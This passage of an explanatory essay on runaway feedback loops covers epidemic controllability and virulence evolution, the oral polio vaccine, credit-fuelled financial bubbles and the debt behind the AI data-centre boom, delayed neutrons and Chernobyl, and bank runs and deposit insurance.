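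Contact tracing can reach some of these people before they infect others. Fraser and colleagues simulated outbreaks with 75, 90 or 100 percent effective isolation, with and without perfect tracing. When θ was low, tracing added little because isolation was enough. When θ was very high, tracing could not stop the spread. At intermediate values of θ, tracing could cut transmission by up to a further factor of four if isolation was at least 90 percent effective.

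The table gives their estimates for four viruses, with the threshold 1/R₀ worked out from them.

| Virus | R₀ | θ | 1/R₀ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | under 11% | 25–50% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 10–25% | Isolation and tracing together are enough |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30–50% | 5% or more | Very hard to control even with both |
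| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | 20% or more | Both would have done little early on |

HIV is harder to control than SARS, even though their R₀ values are similar, because people with HIV can infect others for years before they develop AIDS. The figures for influenza are the least certain, since the upper limit of 21 comes from a single outbreak at a boys' boarding school. Smallpox does not test the prediction, because a vaccine helped eradicate it.

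The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and that isolation begins as soon as symptoms appear. Delays raise θ because people then infect others between falling ill and being isolated.

### SARS and COVID-19

SARS infected more than 8,000 people in 30 countries in 2002 and 2003 and killed about 800. Health workers stopped it by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts, without a vaccine or an effective drug. According to *Evaluation of Border Entry Screening for Infectious Diseases in Humans*, the amount of virus in patients peaked about ten days after symptoms began, so health workers had time to isolate them before they were most infectious. Doctors reported no case of someone passing on SARS before falling ill.

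Fraser and colleagues published their threshold after SARS had ended, so COVID-19, sixteen years later, was a fairer test of it. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020) used 40 pairs of people in which one had infected the other, along with the epidemic's early growth in China, to estimate an R₀ of 2.0 and a generation time of five days. Its estimate of θ, which includes infections from contaminated surfaces, was 62 percent, above the 50 percent threshold for an R₀ of 2.

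The next table puts these figures into the formula, taking an R₀ of 3 and the highest plausible θ, 11 percent, for SARS.

| Share of people with symptoms isolated at once | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 1.2 |

COVID-19 was the less contagious of the two on these estimates, yet isolating everyone with symptoms would have slowed it greatly but not stopped it. At a gain of 1.24, infections grow about ninefold in fifty days, compared with a thousandfold at a gain of 2.

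Other estimates also put θ above the threshold, but not by a wide margin. Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, attributed 35 percent of transmission to people who had not yet developed symptoms and 24 percent to people who never did, or 59 percent in total. *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2* estimates that 53 percent of infectiousness comes before symptoms and that R₀ is 2.19, which gives a threshold of 46 percent. But Ferretti's range for θ runs from 50 to 92 percent, so its lower end only just reaches the threshold. Buitrago-Garcia, Ipekci and colleagues (2022), in *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, found that published estimates varied enormously and that most of the models behind them had limited credibility.

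The uncertainty matters less than it seems, because real isolation is far from perfect. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* (Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski, 2020) reports that the average delay between first symptoms and hospitalisation fell from about 6.5 days to 2 in January 2020. With an R₀ of 2, the shorter delay would have stopped the outbreak only if θ had started below 27 percent.

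They also warn against relying on θ measured late in an outbreak, because it can rise when control measures are working. If 10 percent of transmission is hidden at first and officials halve the time that sick people spend in the community, the hidden share rises to 18 percent, only because sick people infect fewer others.

The threshold had already been published, and Fraser and colleagues had urged health workers to measure θ from the first few hundred cases of any new disease. There was also an early sign that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. Ferretti and colleagues describe 240 early patients in Wuhan who had not been to any live-animal or seafood market, of whom 200 could not recall contact with anyone who had respiratory symptoms. Some had probably forgotten or not noticed such contact, but it is unlikely that so many had. Yet the estimate of θ appeared on 31 March 2020,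 when the virus had already spread around the world. Recognizing the problem in time depended on someone collecting the right data within a few doublings.

### What limits control in practice

In theory, fast contact tracing can make up for hidden spread. *Critical Thresholds in Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Epidemic Control* (2025) estimates that tracing alone can contain infections with an R₀ below about 3.1, and that adding strong social distancing raises the limit to about 12.9. Phone apps were supposed to make tracing fast enough during the COVID-19 pandemic, but *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification* concludes that they had limited impact. Part of the difficulty is that losses at each step of tracing multiply. If health workers find half of all infections and persuade half of those people's contacts to stay at home in time, they prevent only about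 a quarter of transmission, which lowers an R₀ of 2 to 1.5.

Many other things can make an outbreak harder to control than R₀ and θ suggest. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, a 2026 Royal Society paper by Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, groups them by pathogen, population and available measures. A disease with mild or common symptoms is harder to spot, particularly when similar illnesses are going around. A short generation time leaves tracers less time to find contacts. The pathogen can also change during the outbreak, as when the more contagious Alpha variant of COVID-19 caused a surge in Britain.

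People's willingness to cooperate depends partly on what it costs them. Someone who loses a week's pay by staying at home bears the cost of protecting others, the reverse of the dye works' externality. Thompson and colleagues therefore suggest that governments may need to replace the lost income. Stigma also discourages cooperation, as it did with mpox in 2022. Fear can help, because people take more care to avoid a disease as deadly as Ebola.

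An epidemic can outgrow the measures available to control it. Contact tracing works while there are few cases, but once there are more cases than tracers can interview, missed contacts lead to more cases, which overload the tracers further. Officials then have to use measures that apply to everybody, such as closing workplaces, which do society far more harm. Tests can also be scarce, and the best way to allocate them is not obvious. In *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*, Demers, Fagan and colleagues (2023) found that more spread before symptoms does not always justify giving more tests to people without symptoms.

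New tools can also make a disease controllable long after it has spread. A blood test reveals HIV years before AIDS develops, and drugs can now suppress the virus enough to prevent transmission.

Controlling an epidemic can mean eliminating the disease from a region, as with Ebola, keeping the reproduction number below 1, as Britain did with mpox, or keeping severe cases within what hospitals can handle. Most countries did not eliminate COVID-19, but they could keep severe cases within hospital capacity once vaccines had made severe illness rarer. The Royal Society paper grew out of discussions among modellers and does not measure how much each factor matters, so it is more useful as a checklist than for predicting which outbreaks will escape control.

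### Do epidemics become milder by themselves?

For much of the twentieth century, many biologists expected every disease to become harmless eventually, because a germ that kills its host loses its means of spreading. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, explain why this need not happen. When a disease can kill, the basic reproduction number becomes

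R₀ = β / (γ + δ)

where δ is the rate at which the disease kills. If nothing else changes, a lower δ raises R₀, and milder strains win. But a strain that multiplies faster may both kill more often and infect more people per day, so β rises with δ.

Suppose someone with a mild strain of a disease infects 0.1 people a day for 20 days, someone with a moderate strain 0.25 a day for 16 days, and someone with a deadly strain 0.3 a day for 10 days. They infect 2, 4 and 3 people respectively, so the moderate strain spreads best. The disease should therefore evolve toward the moderate strain's deadliness, whether it starts out milder or deadlier.

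The best-known example is myxomatosis, a rabbit disease. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control European rabbits, another introduced species that had become a pest. The original strain killed 99.8 percent of infected rabbits, usually within 10 to 12 days. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly weaker strains had become dominant within two years. Rabbits infected with these strains lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus from the rabbits' skin. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* adds that the weakest strains also spread poorly, because rabbits' immune systems could control them. The same pattern appeared in Europe after a landowner released the virus in France in 1952.

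Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) report in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* that most strains from 1951 to 1980, though milder than the original, still killed 60 to 95 percent of laboratory rabbits. Meanwhile, wild rabbits evolved resistance, and by the 1990s some strains killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original had. When they tested five newer strains, three killed every rabbit, while another was much weaker. These strains cause a different form of the disease, in which the immune system collapses and bacteria invade the body, so the researchers caution against comparing their death rates directly with those of the older strains.

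*Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* finds that resistance rose in steps instead of steadily, and attributes this to outside influences such as food supply and the insects that carry the virus. The process was therefore not a simple arms race between the rabbits and the virus.

Human diseases show no general trend towards mildness. Kun and colleagues cite studies in which HIV became less virulent in Uganda, stayed the same in Switzerland, and became more virulent in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States. Smallpox grew deadlier over the centuries. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* also notes that experiments have not confirmed a universal trend towards harmlessness. The trade-off theory has little support. A review of the link between virulence and transmission found only nine studies,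 and their combined result was not statistically significant.

A germ's dependence on its host gives the host little protection, because the germ only needs the host to be healthy enough to infect others. People who die of COVID-19, for example, usually die after they have stopped being infectious, so their deaths barely slow its spread.

### A vaccine that spreads

A contagious virus can also protect people. The oral polio vaccine, which Albert Sabin developed in the 1950s, contains live but weakened polioviruses. They multiply in a child's gut and leave the body in the stool for several weeks, so they can infect the child's family and playmates and make some of them immune too. This helped protect children whom vaccinators never reached. The vaccine was also cheap and needed no needles. Polio cases worldwide have fallen by more than 99 percent since 1988, mostly because of this vaccine.

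The weakened virus can mutate as it multiplies and regain the power to paralyse. It paralyses roughly one vaccinated child or close contact for every few million doses. The vaccine virus has a gain below 1 and soon dies out where most children are immune, but where many are not, it can circulate for a year or more and accumulate the mutations that make it dangerous. In 2000 and 2001, researchers traced an outbreak of paralysis in Haiti and the Dominican Republic to a descendant of the vaccine virus.

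So the vaccine was most likely to turn harmful where unvaccinated children most needed the extra protection. The remedy was to vaccinate more children there, often with the same vaccine, because immunity kept the gain of the vaccine virus and its dangerous descendants below 1.

Removing the vaccine also proved risky. In 2016 countries stopped using the type 2 strain in routine oral vaccination, since wild type 2 polio had disappeared and the vaccine strain was causing most of the outbreaks. But some descendants of the vaccine strain were still circulating, and the number of children without immunity to them grew every year. In 2020 these viruses paralysed more than a thousand people. Since 2021 health workers have used a redesigned type 2 vaccine that is much less likely to regain the ability to cause paralysis, although it has occasionally done so. Many richer countries use an injected vaccine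 made from killed virus, which cannot cause polio but also doesn't spread to other people and immunise them.

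## Which financial bubbles did lasting damage?

The bubbles that left whole countries poorer for years were mostly housing booms in which banks had lent heavily. Some others hurt few people besides the speculators. A bubble can spread much as an infection does, since people who have made money on an asset give their friends a reason to buy it too. When it runs out of buyers, it collapses instead of dying down like an epidemic, because many owners bought only in the hope of selling at a higher price.

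### The price loop and the credit loop

The price loop, in which buyers push up prices, which attracts more buyers, depends on people expecting the rise to continue. Economists usually call it a bubble when an asset's price climbs well above its fundamental value (what its future income is worth) and then falls sharply. Nobody can observe fundamental value directly, so people can disagree about whether something is a bubble until it bursts.

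Credit forms a second feedback loop. Banks lend against the value of houses, so higher house prices let people borrow more, and their purchases raise prices further. Suppose a bank lends a landlord up to 80 percent of the value of his houses. The houses are worth 100 and he owes 80, so his own stake is 20. If prices rise by 10 percent, his stake grows to 30, which is enough to support houses worth 150, and he can borrow to buy another 40. If prices fall by 10 percent, his stake shrinks to 10, which supports only 50, and he has to sell 40 to get back within the bank's limit. Those sales lower the value of other borrowers' houses.

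If prices fall by 30 percent, the houses are worth 70 and the bank cannot recover all of the 80 it lent. A bank with many such losses lends less to firms that had nothing to do with housing, and they may have to lay off workers. Debt is a clear case of coupling because it spreads losses in this way. A cash buyer would have lost more than the landlord, but no lender would have lost anything.

### Bubbles in the laboratory

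The price loop can start even when everyone knows what an asset is worth. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988), Smith, Suchanek and Williams had people trade a share that paid dividends for a fixed number of periods and then expired. In the standard version, the dividend averaged 24 cents in each of 15 periods, so the share was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each period. The experimenters told the traders this value before every period. Prices still rose above it and then crashed in 14 of 22 experiments.

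Porter and Smith's *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* reviews 72 markets of this kind. Beginners typically drove the price to two or three times the share's value. Business executives and professional dealers did no better than students. In some markets, three graduate students who had read the 1988 paper could bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares, but the beginners' buying overwhelmed their selling. Experience helped most, and groups that had already traded together twice kept prices close to the share's value. Real investors have less chance to learn this because newcomers keep arriving and large crashes are rare.

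Bubbles were bigger when traders could borrow. Porter and Smith's measure of how far prices strayed from value averaged 1.21 among beginners in the standard markets and 3.64 among beginners with interest-free loans, though the second figure comes from only two markets. Ackert, Charupat and colleagues (2002), in *Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets*, found that bubbles were much milder when traders used their own money and could bet on a fall in prices. But their borrowers started with a loan of $100, and anyone who finished with less than that earned nothing. Borrowers kept all their gains but could pass some of their losses to the experimenters, so this protection from losses may explain the bubbles as well as the borrowing does.

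### The record since 1870

In *Leveraged Bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) studied the effect of credit in 17 rich countries from 1870 to 2013. They count a bubble when the inflation-adjusted price of shares or houses rises more than one standard deviation above its trend in that country and then falls by more than 15 percent within three years. They found 98 share bubbles, which lasted about two years on average, and 41 housing bubbles, which lasted about three.

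They then compared recessions by whether a bubble had formed during the preceding years of growth, and whether bank lending had grown faster or slower than its historical average. They adjusted for growth, investment, inflation, interest rates and the balance of payments with other countries when the recession began. Five years after the start of a recession without a bubble, income per head was typically about 7 percent above its previous peak. The table shows how many percentage points lower income per head was after each kind of bubble.

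| Bubble before the recession | Growth of bank lending | 1870–2013 | 1948–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Slow | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Shares | Fast | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Housing | Slow | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Housing | Fast | 8.5 | 7.5 |

After a housing bubble with fast lending, income per head was still slightly below its old peak five years later. The 2.4 for share bubbles with slow lending and both post-war figures for share bubbles could easily be due to chance. Jordà and colleagues still found damage after housing bubbles with fast lending when they left out the years around the Great Depression, left out the 2008 crisis, or accounted separately for financial crises.

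Their counts of recessions since the Second World War show a similar difference. A financial crisis accompanied 14 of the 25 recessions that followed a housing bubble, with or without a simultaneous share bubble, 7 of the 37 that followed a share bubble alone, and 2 of the 26 that followed no bubble.

Credit's share of the harm is less certain. Housing bubbles with fast lending did 4.5 points more harm than those with slow lending, but if the two estimates are independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. For share bubbles, *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2016) found no significant effect of credit in data from before 2007. The case that credit matters rests more on its ability to predict which recessions will involve a financial crisis, especially after bubbles in both shares and housing.

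None of this proves that bubbles caused the losses. Share prices may collapse because investors expect a recession that has other causes, and banks may lend most freely in economies that are already heading for trouble. The definition depends on hindsight, because a boom counts as a bubble only if prices later crash. Figures for bank lending leave out loans from other lenders, which were important in the United States before 2008. Income per head after five years doesn't show who lost their home or job, or whether the boom paid for anything useful.

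### Can anyone see a crash coming?

The economist Eugene Fama has argued that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles in advance. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested this claim in *Bubbles for Fama*. They found 40 cases since 1928 in which the shares of an American industry at least doubled in two years and also beat the whole market by 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases, the shares then fell by at least 40 percent at some point in the next two years, which they counted as a crash.

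Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after such a rise, investors in these industries earned about zero, much the same as in the rest of the market. But a steeper rise made a crash far more likely:

| Minimum rise over two years | Share that crashed, United States | Share that crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

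Average returns were no worse because some industries kept rising, and even those that crashed usually rose further first. On average, their shares peaked about six months after the first warning, at prices 30 percent higher. In Germany, the warning about technology shares came 23 months before the peak. An investor who bet on a fall at the first warning might have run out of money before prices fell, so people who can see a bubble often can't afford to act as a balancing loop.

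Crashes were more likely if prices had become more volatile or had begun rising faster, if companies were issuing many new shares, and if the newest firms' shares had risen most. In the American data, fast-growing sales did not help distinguish booms that lasted from those that crashed. The 80 percent comes from only 15 cases, and several of the 40 belong to the same boom, including four from the technology bubble of the 1990s.

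Financial crises are also somewhat predictable. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues found in *Predictable Financial Crises* that when credit and asset prices have both grown rapidly for three years, a country has about a 40 percent chance of a crisis in the next three, compared with 7 percent in normal times. Officials who acted on every such warning would be wrong more often than right, but as with screening for weeds, acting can be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm. Some remedies, however, can do great harm themselves. Jordà and colleagues cite an estimate that interest rates high enough to stop the American housing boom of the 2000s would have caused a deeper slump than the crash did, though they call such estimates imprecise.

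### Can a bubble leave something worth having?

The economist Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that bubbles help new technologies spread. In her account, speculators pay for far more canals, railways or cables than cautious investors would, the crash wipes out much of their money, and later businesses build on what is left. William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, defends a similar view but adds that the investments must be potentially useful and the losses must stay out of the banking system. The American housing bubble of the 2000s met neither condition, since it paid for unwanted houses and brought down banks.

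A useful asset does not by itself justify a bubble, because somebody might have built it later anyway. Suppose a railway costs 100 and is worth 6 a year to its users, and that without the bubble investors would have built it ten years later. The bubble added only ten years of use, worth 60. If the money could have earned 4 a year elsewhere during those years, or 40 in total, the gain is 20. If a third of the railway duplicates another line, the ten years are worth only 40 and the gain is zero, before counting the damage from a crash.

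Britain's railway mania is the usual example of a productive bubble. Railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Buyers often paid only a tenth of a share's price at first and owed the rest when the company asked for it, so they were in effect borrowing. Many had to pay the rest in 1846 and 1847, when Britain was also paying for grain imports after bad harvests, and the combined strain contributed to a financial crisis in 1847. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had authorised, but the projects approved between 1844 and 1846 still led to more than 6,000 miles of railway, over half the length of Britain's present network.

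Many of those lines would probably have been built without the mania. Britain already had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, and the best routes were profitable. Belgium's government had begun planning a national network in 1834 without waiting for speculators. Rival companies in Britain often built competing lines between the same towns, and the historian Mark Casson estimates that a well-planned network could have given much the same service in 1914 with about 13,000 miles of line instead of 20,000. The mania gave Britain railways sooner but with a good deal of waste, and it is hard to say whether the years gained were worth it.

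The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s was similar but involved more debt. American telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay cable, encouraged by a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. In 1998, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated from the available data that traffic was doubling about once a year. Few investors checked the claim, though they could have known that the companies were building too much.

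After the telecom crash, most of the fibre lay unused. Global Crossing, which had spent billions on undersea cables, went bankrupt in 2002 and sold a 61.5 percent stake for $250 million. New owners could offer cheap capacity, which helped companies that sent video and other data over the internet. But engineers had learned to send many colours of light through a single fibre, so the industry could have carried much of the later traffic on fewer cables. The bubble probably made capacity cheaper for some years without making the modern internet possible.

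Telecom lenders lost enormous sums, but the American recession of 2001 was short and mild. Bondholders and shareholders bore much of the loss, and few banks failed. Debt seems to do the most harm to the wider economy when households owe it or when banks hold too much of it.

### How much debt is in the AI boom?

Technology companies are spending heavily on data centres and chips because they expect demand for AI to grow. Some also expect AI to speed up its own development. Under the definition Jordà and colleagues use, nobody can tell whether this is a bubble unless prices crash, but we can still ask who would lose if AI revenue fell short.

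A year ago, the losses from an AI crash would have fallen mostly on shareholders. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought a crash was unlikely to cause a financial crisis because debt was not paying for the boom. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) still judged the risks moderate in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but they expected companies to borrow much more. By October, Eren (2026), in *Building AI on credit*, described a rising share of long-term debt and complex arrangements that keep obligations off companies' balance sheets. The Bank of England estimates that the largest data-centre companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI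 Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

Those bonds are the most visible part of the borrowing. A technology company can also sign a long lease on a data centre that somebody else owns. The owner borrows against the promised rent, and under American accounting rules the lease does not appear as a liability until the building comes into use. Researchers at the BIS call such arrangements "shadow borrowing". One example is Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 percent of the venture that owns it, which kept the full debt off Meta's books.

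Lichtenberg also reports the European Central Bank's estimate that eight companies had over $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, more than all the liabilities on their balance sheets. The US Federal Reserve counted over $3 trillion at seven companies. The two totals overlap and use different methods, so adding them would be a mistake. Both also cover payments due over many years, and some of that money will buy things the companies can use profitably.

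One of the eight companies is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to its securities filing of 2 November 2026, it had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The commitments equal about thirteen years of sales at that rate, but revenue had grown 47 percent since the previous quarter. If it kept growing at that quarterly rate for another year, it would reach about $79 billion a quarter, and the commitments would equal less than three years of sales. If it grew 10 percent a quarter instead, they would equal about nine years of sales. Sales also have to cover the company's other costs, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

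Other companies expect to receive the money Anthropic has committed to spend, so a shortfall at one firm would spread to others. Some of those companies are also its investors. Nvidia sells AI chips and owns stakes in Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, while Amazon and Alphabet have recorded income from the rising value of their stakes in Anthropic. Chipmakers also often help finance their customers' purchases. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. Some of Anthropic's growth must come from real customers, but sales figures are less independent evidence of demand when sellers finance the buyers.

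The equipment also wears out faster than railways or cables. Technology companies usually spread the cost of AI servers over five or six years in their accounts, but a better chip can make an old one uneconomic before then. Suppose a data-centre owner borrows 80 to buy chips and repays 8 a year for ten years. If the chips are worthless after five years, the owner still owes 40. Older chips can still handle less demanding work after five years, and buildings and power connections last for decades. But investors who buy failed data centres may get less of lasting use than those who bought unused fibre.

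The evidence on lenders is more reassuring. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes a stress test in which losses on AI debt reach $140 billion and investors outside the regulated banks take most of the first losses. In 2009 the IMF put worldwide losses from the previous crisis at $3.4 trillion, although its estimate covered a much wider range of loans. However, Wu (2026), in *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*, reports concern at the BIS that AI money flows through loosely regulated private credit, meaning funds that lend directly to companies. Banks and insurers have ties to these funds, and the Bank of England thinks such links make trouble in one market more likely to spread to others.

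A fall in share prices could do harm even if every borrower repaid their debts. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would cost American households about $20 trillion, and households tend to spend less after large losses. For now the AI boom looks more like the telecom boom than the housing bubble of the 2000s, because the main borrowers are companies. It would look more like the housing bubble if banks took on much more of the debt, directly or through loans to private funds.

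## What happened when people slowed or interrupted a runaway process?

Epidemics, housing bubbles and introduced toads differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference made one more harmful than another. A better test changes one feature of the same feedback loop. Physicists can calculate how a nuclear reactor would behave if fission released all its neutrons at once. Economists can compare banks with and without deposit insurance, or falling markets with and without a pause in trading. The reactor calculation comes closest to isolating one feature, because governments tend to introduce insurance and trading halts during a crisis, along with other changes.

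### Delayed neutrons in a reactor

In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape or are absorbed by other materials, and the rest split more nuclei. Operators hold power steady by keeping the gain from one generation of neutrons to the next at 1, and they can lower the gain with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

Most of the new neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear at once. About 0.65 percent appear later, when fragments of the split nuclei decay. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text for a Canadian type of reactor, gives a generation time of 0.001 seconds for prompt neutrons and about 13 seconds for delayed ones. The average is

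0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

so a tiny share of late neutrons makes the average generation 85 times longer.

Suppose a reactor is running at 60 percent of full power when the gain rises to 1.0005. After 1,000 generations, the power reaches 99 percent. That takes about 85 seconds with the delayed neutrons but one second without them, and even a fast emergency shutdown system needs about a second to take effect.

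The *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook, uses a much shorter generation time for prompt neutrons and concludes that nobody could control a reactor with them alone. The table shows how much the power would grow in one second at a gain of 1.0005.

| Prompt generation time | With delayed neutrons | With prompt neutrons only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 seconds | 0.6% | 65% |
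| 0.00005 seconds | 0.6% | about 22,000-fold |

Even with the delayed neutrons, about twelve generations pass before the shutdown system acts. The system is still fast enough, because a gain so close to 1 adds little in twelve generations. The speed margin is therefore better measured by how much the process grows before anyone can respond, which depends on the gain as well as the generation time and response time.

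Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while the gain is small. Prompt neutrons make up 99.35 percent of the total, so they can make the reaction grow by themselves once the gain exceeds 1/0.9935, or about 1.0065. According to *CANDU Fundamentals*, the gain in the Chernobyl reactor exceeded this threshold by about 0.025 in 1986, and the reactor's power rose from a low level to roughly a hundred times full power in less than two seconds.

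In the Chernobyl reactor, a rise in power could cause a further rise. Graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium, while water carried away heat and absorbed some neutrons. When power rose, more water boiled into steam, which absorbs far fewer neutrons, so more were left to split uranium and power rose again. In most other power reactors, water slows the neutrons, so boiling makes them less likely to split uranium and counteracts the rise in power.

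On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the operators were running a test at low power and had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. When they started an emergency shutdown, the rods needed almost twenty seconds to go all the way in, and the reaction grew faster than that. The rods also had graphite sections at their ends, which pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor and at first strengthened the chain reaction there. Soviet engineers later modified the remaining reactors of this type to weaken the feedback from steam and insert the rods faster.

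### Why depositors run

Depositors can ask for their money at any time, although the bank has put most of it into loans that take years to repay. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that this arrangement is useful to depositors but can also lead to a run that ruins a sound bank.

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) gives the example of a bank that invests $1 from each of 100 people. Each dollar invested is worth $1 if the bank sells early and $2 if it waits. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only those 25 do, it pays out $32 and the other $68 grows to $136, which gives the remaining 75 people $1.81 each. Cautious people prefer this to investing alone, because they get $1.28 instead of $1 if they need the money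 early.

If n people withdraw early, each person who waits gets

2(100 − 1.28n) / (100 − n)

| People who withdraw early | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 | nothing |

A depositor who can wait should do so if they expect at most 56 people to withdraw, and should withdraw the $1.28 if they expect more. The bank's investments are equally good in both cases. A false newspaper story could start a run even among people who know it is false, if they expect others to act on it.

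The bank could prevent the run by announcing that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask. Anyone who waits is then sure of $1.81 and has no reason to hurry, so the bank never has to turn anyone away. But if 35 people really need their money, ten of them have to go without. Deposit insurance avoids this problem. A government can promise to pay everyone in full, and people believe it because it can raise taxes. In the model, the promise stops people from running, so the government may never have to pay.

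### Runs before and after deposit insurance

Real runs have mostly destroyed banks that were already in trouble. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses old newspapers to identify 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Most of these banks survived. Runs led to failure 59 percent of the time among the weakest tenth of banks, but seldom among the strongest tenth. The runs closest to the model are 53 that began with misinformation or confusion. Only 11 percent of these ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent.

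This counts against the idea that fear alone often ruins sound banks, but the sound banks had ways to interrupt a run. Some borrowed from other banks, and 28 percent of the runs that banks survived involved a temporary suspension of withdrawals. Banks that suspended and reopened may have been sound enough to survive anyway, so the figures do not show how many survived because they suspended withdrawals.

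More than 9,000 American banks failed in the four years before federal deposit insurance began in January 1934. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Insurance does not explain the whole drop, because many of the weakest banks had already closed, officials had inspected the rest, and the economy was recovering. But the calm lasted, and in 1983 Diamond and Dybvig wrote that institutions created since the Depression had successfully prevented runs. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, notes that the number of countries with deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after their paper.

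Deposit insurance also removes a check on banks, since insured depositors have little reason to care how a bank uses their money. A failing bank can raise its interest rates to attract new deposits, each just below the insured limit. Diamond and Dybvig left risky lending out of their model but expected that insured banks would need regulation to prevent it.

Two studies suggest that deposit insurance can stop bank runs while making banks more likely to lose money. Some of the best evidence comes from eight American states that insured deposits at state banks early in the twentieth century. Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski found that these banks attracted more deposits and took more risks than uninsured national banks. All eight schemes had collapsed or closed by 1930. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit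 insurance was associated with more banking crises, especially where legal and regulatory institutions were weak. This comparison is less convincing than the one between banks, because countries may adopt insurance when they expect trouble.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 it announced a loss and a plan to raise capital, and its customers rushed to withdraw their money. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) compares the run with earlier ones.

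| Bank | Year | Share of deposits insured | Share withdrawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
| Wachovia | 2008 | 61% | 4% | 19 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 day |

Customers had asked to withdraw another 62 percent of deposits the next day, but regulators closed the bank first. It lost deposits about 30 times as fast per business day as Washington Mutual.

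Phones and online banking explain only part of the difference, because large companies, which accounted for most of the withdrawals in these runs, could already move money electronically in 1984. The St. Louis Fed puts more weight on the connections between depositors. Many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were start-ups with the same investors. Those investors advised them to leave, and the start-ups talked to one another during the run. News that might have taken days to reach unconnected customers reached them within hours.

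A study by the FDIC (2026), the agency that insures American deposits, used transaction records from Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks that failed in spring 2023. Uninsured depositors ran, while retail customers whose deposits were fully insured generally stayed. This is good evidence that deposit insurance works, since both groups used the same banks at the same time, but it is imperfect because large depositors also had better connections and more reason to follow the news.

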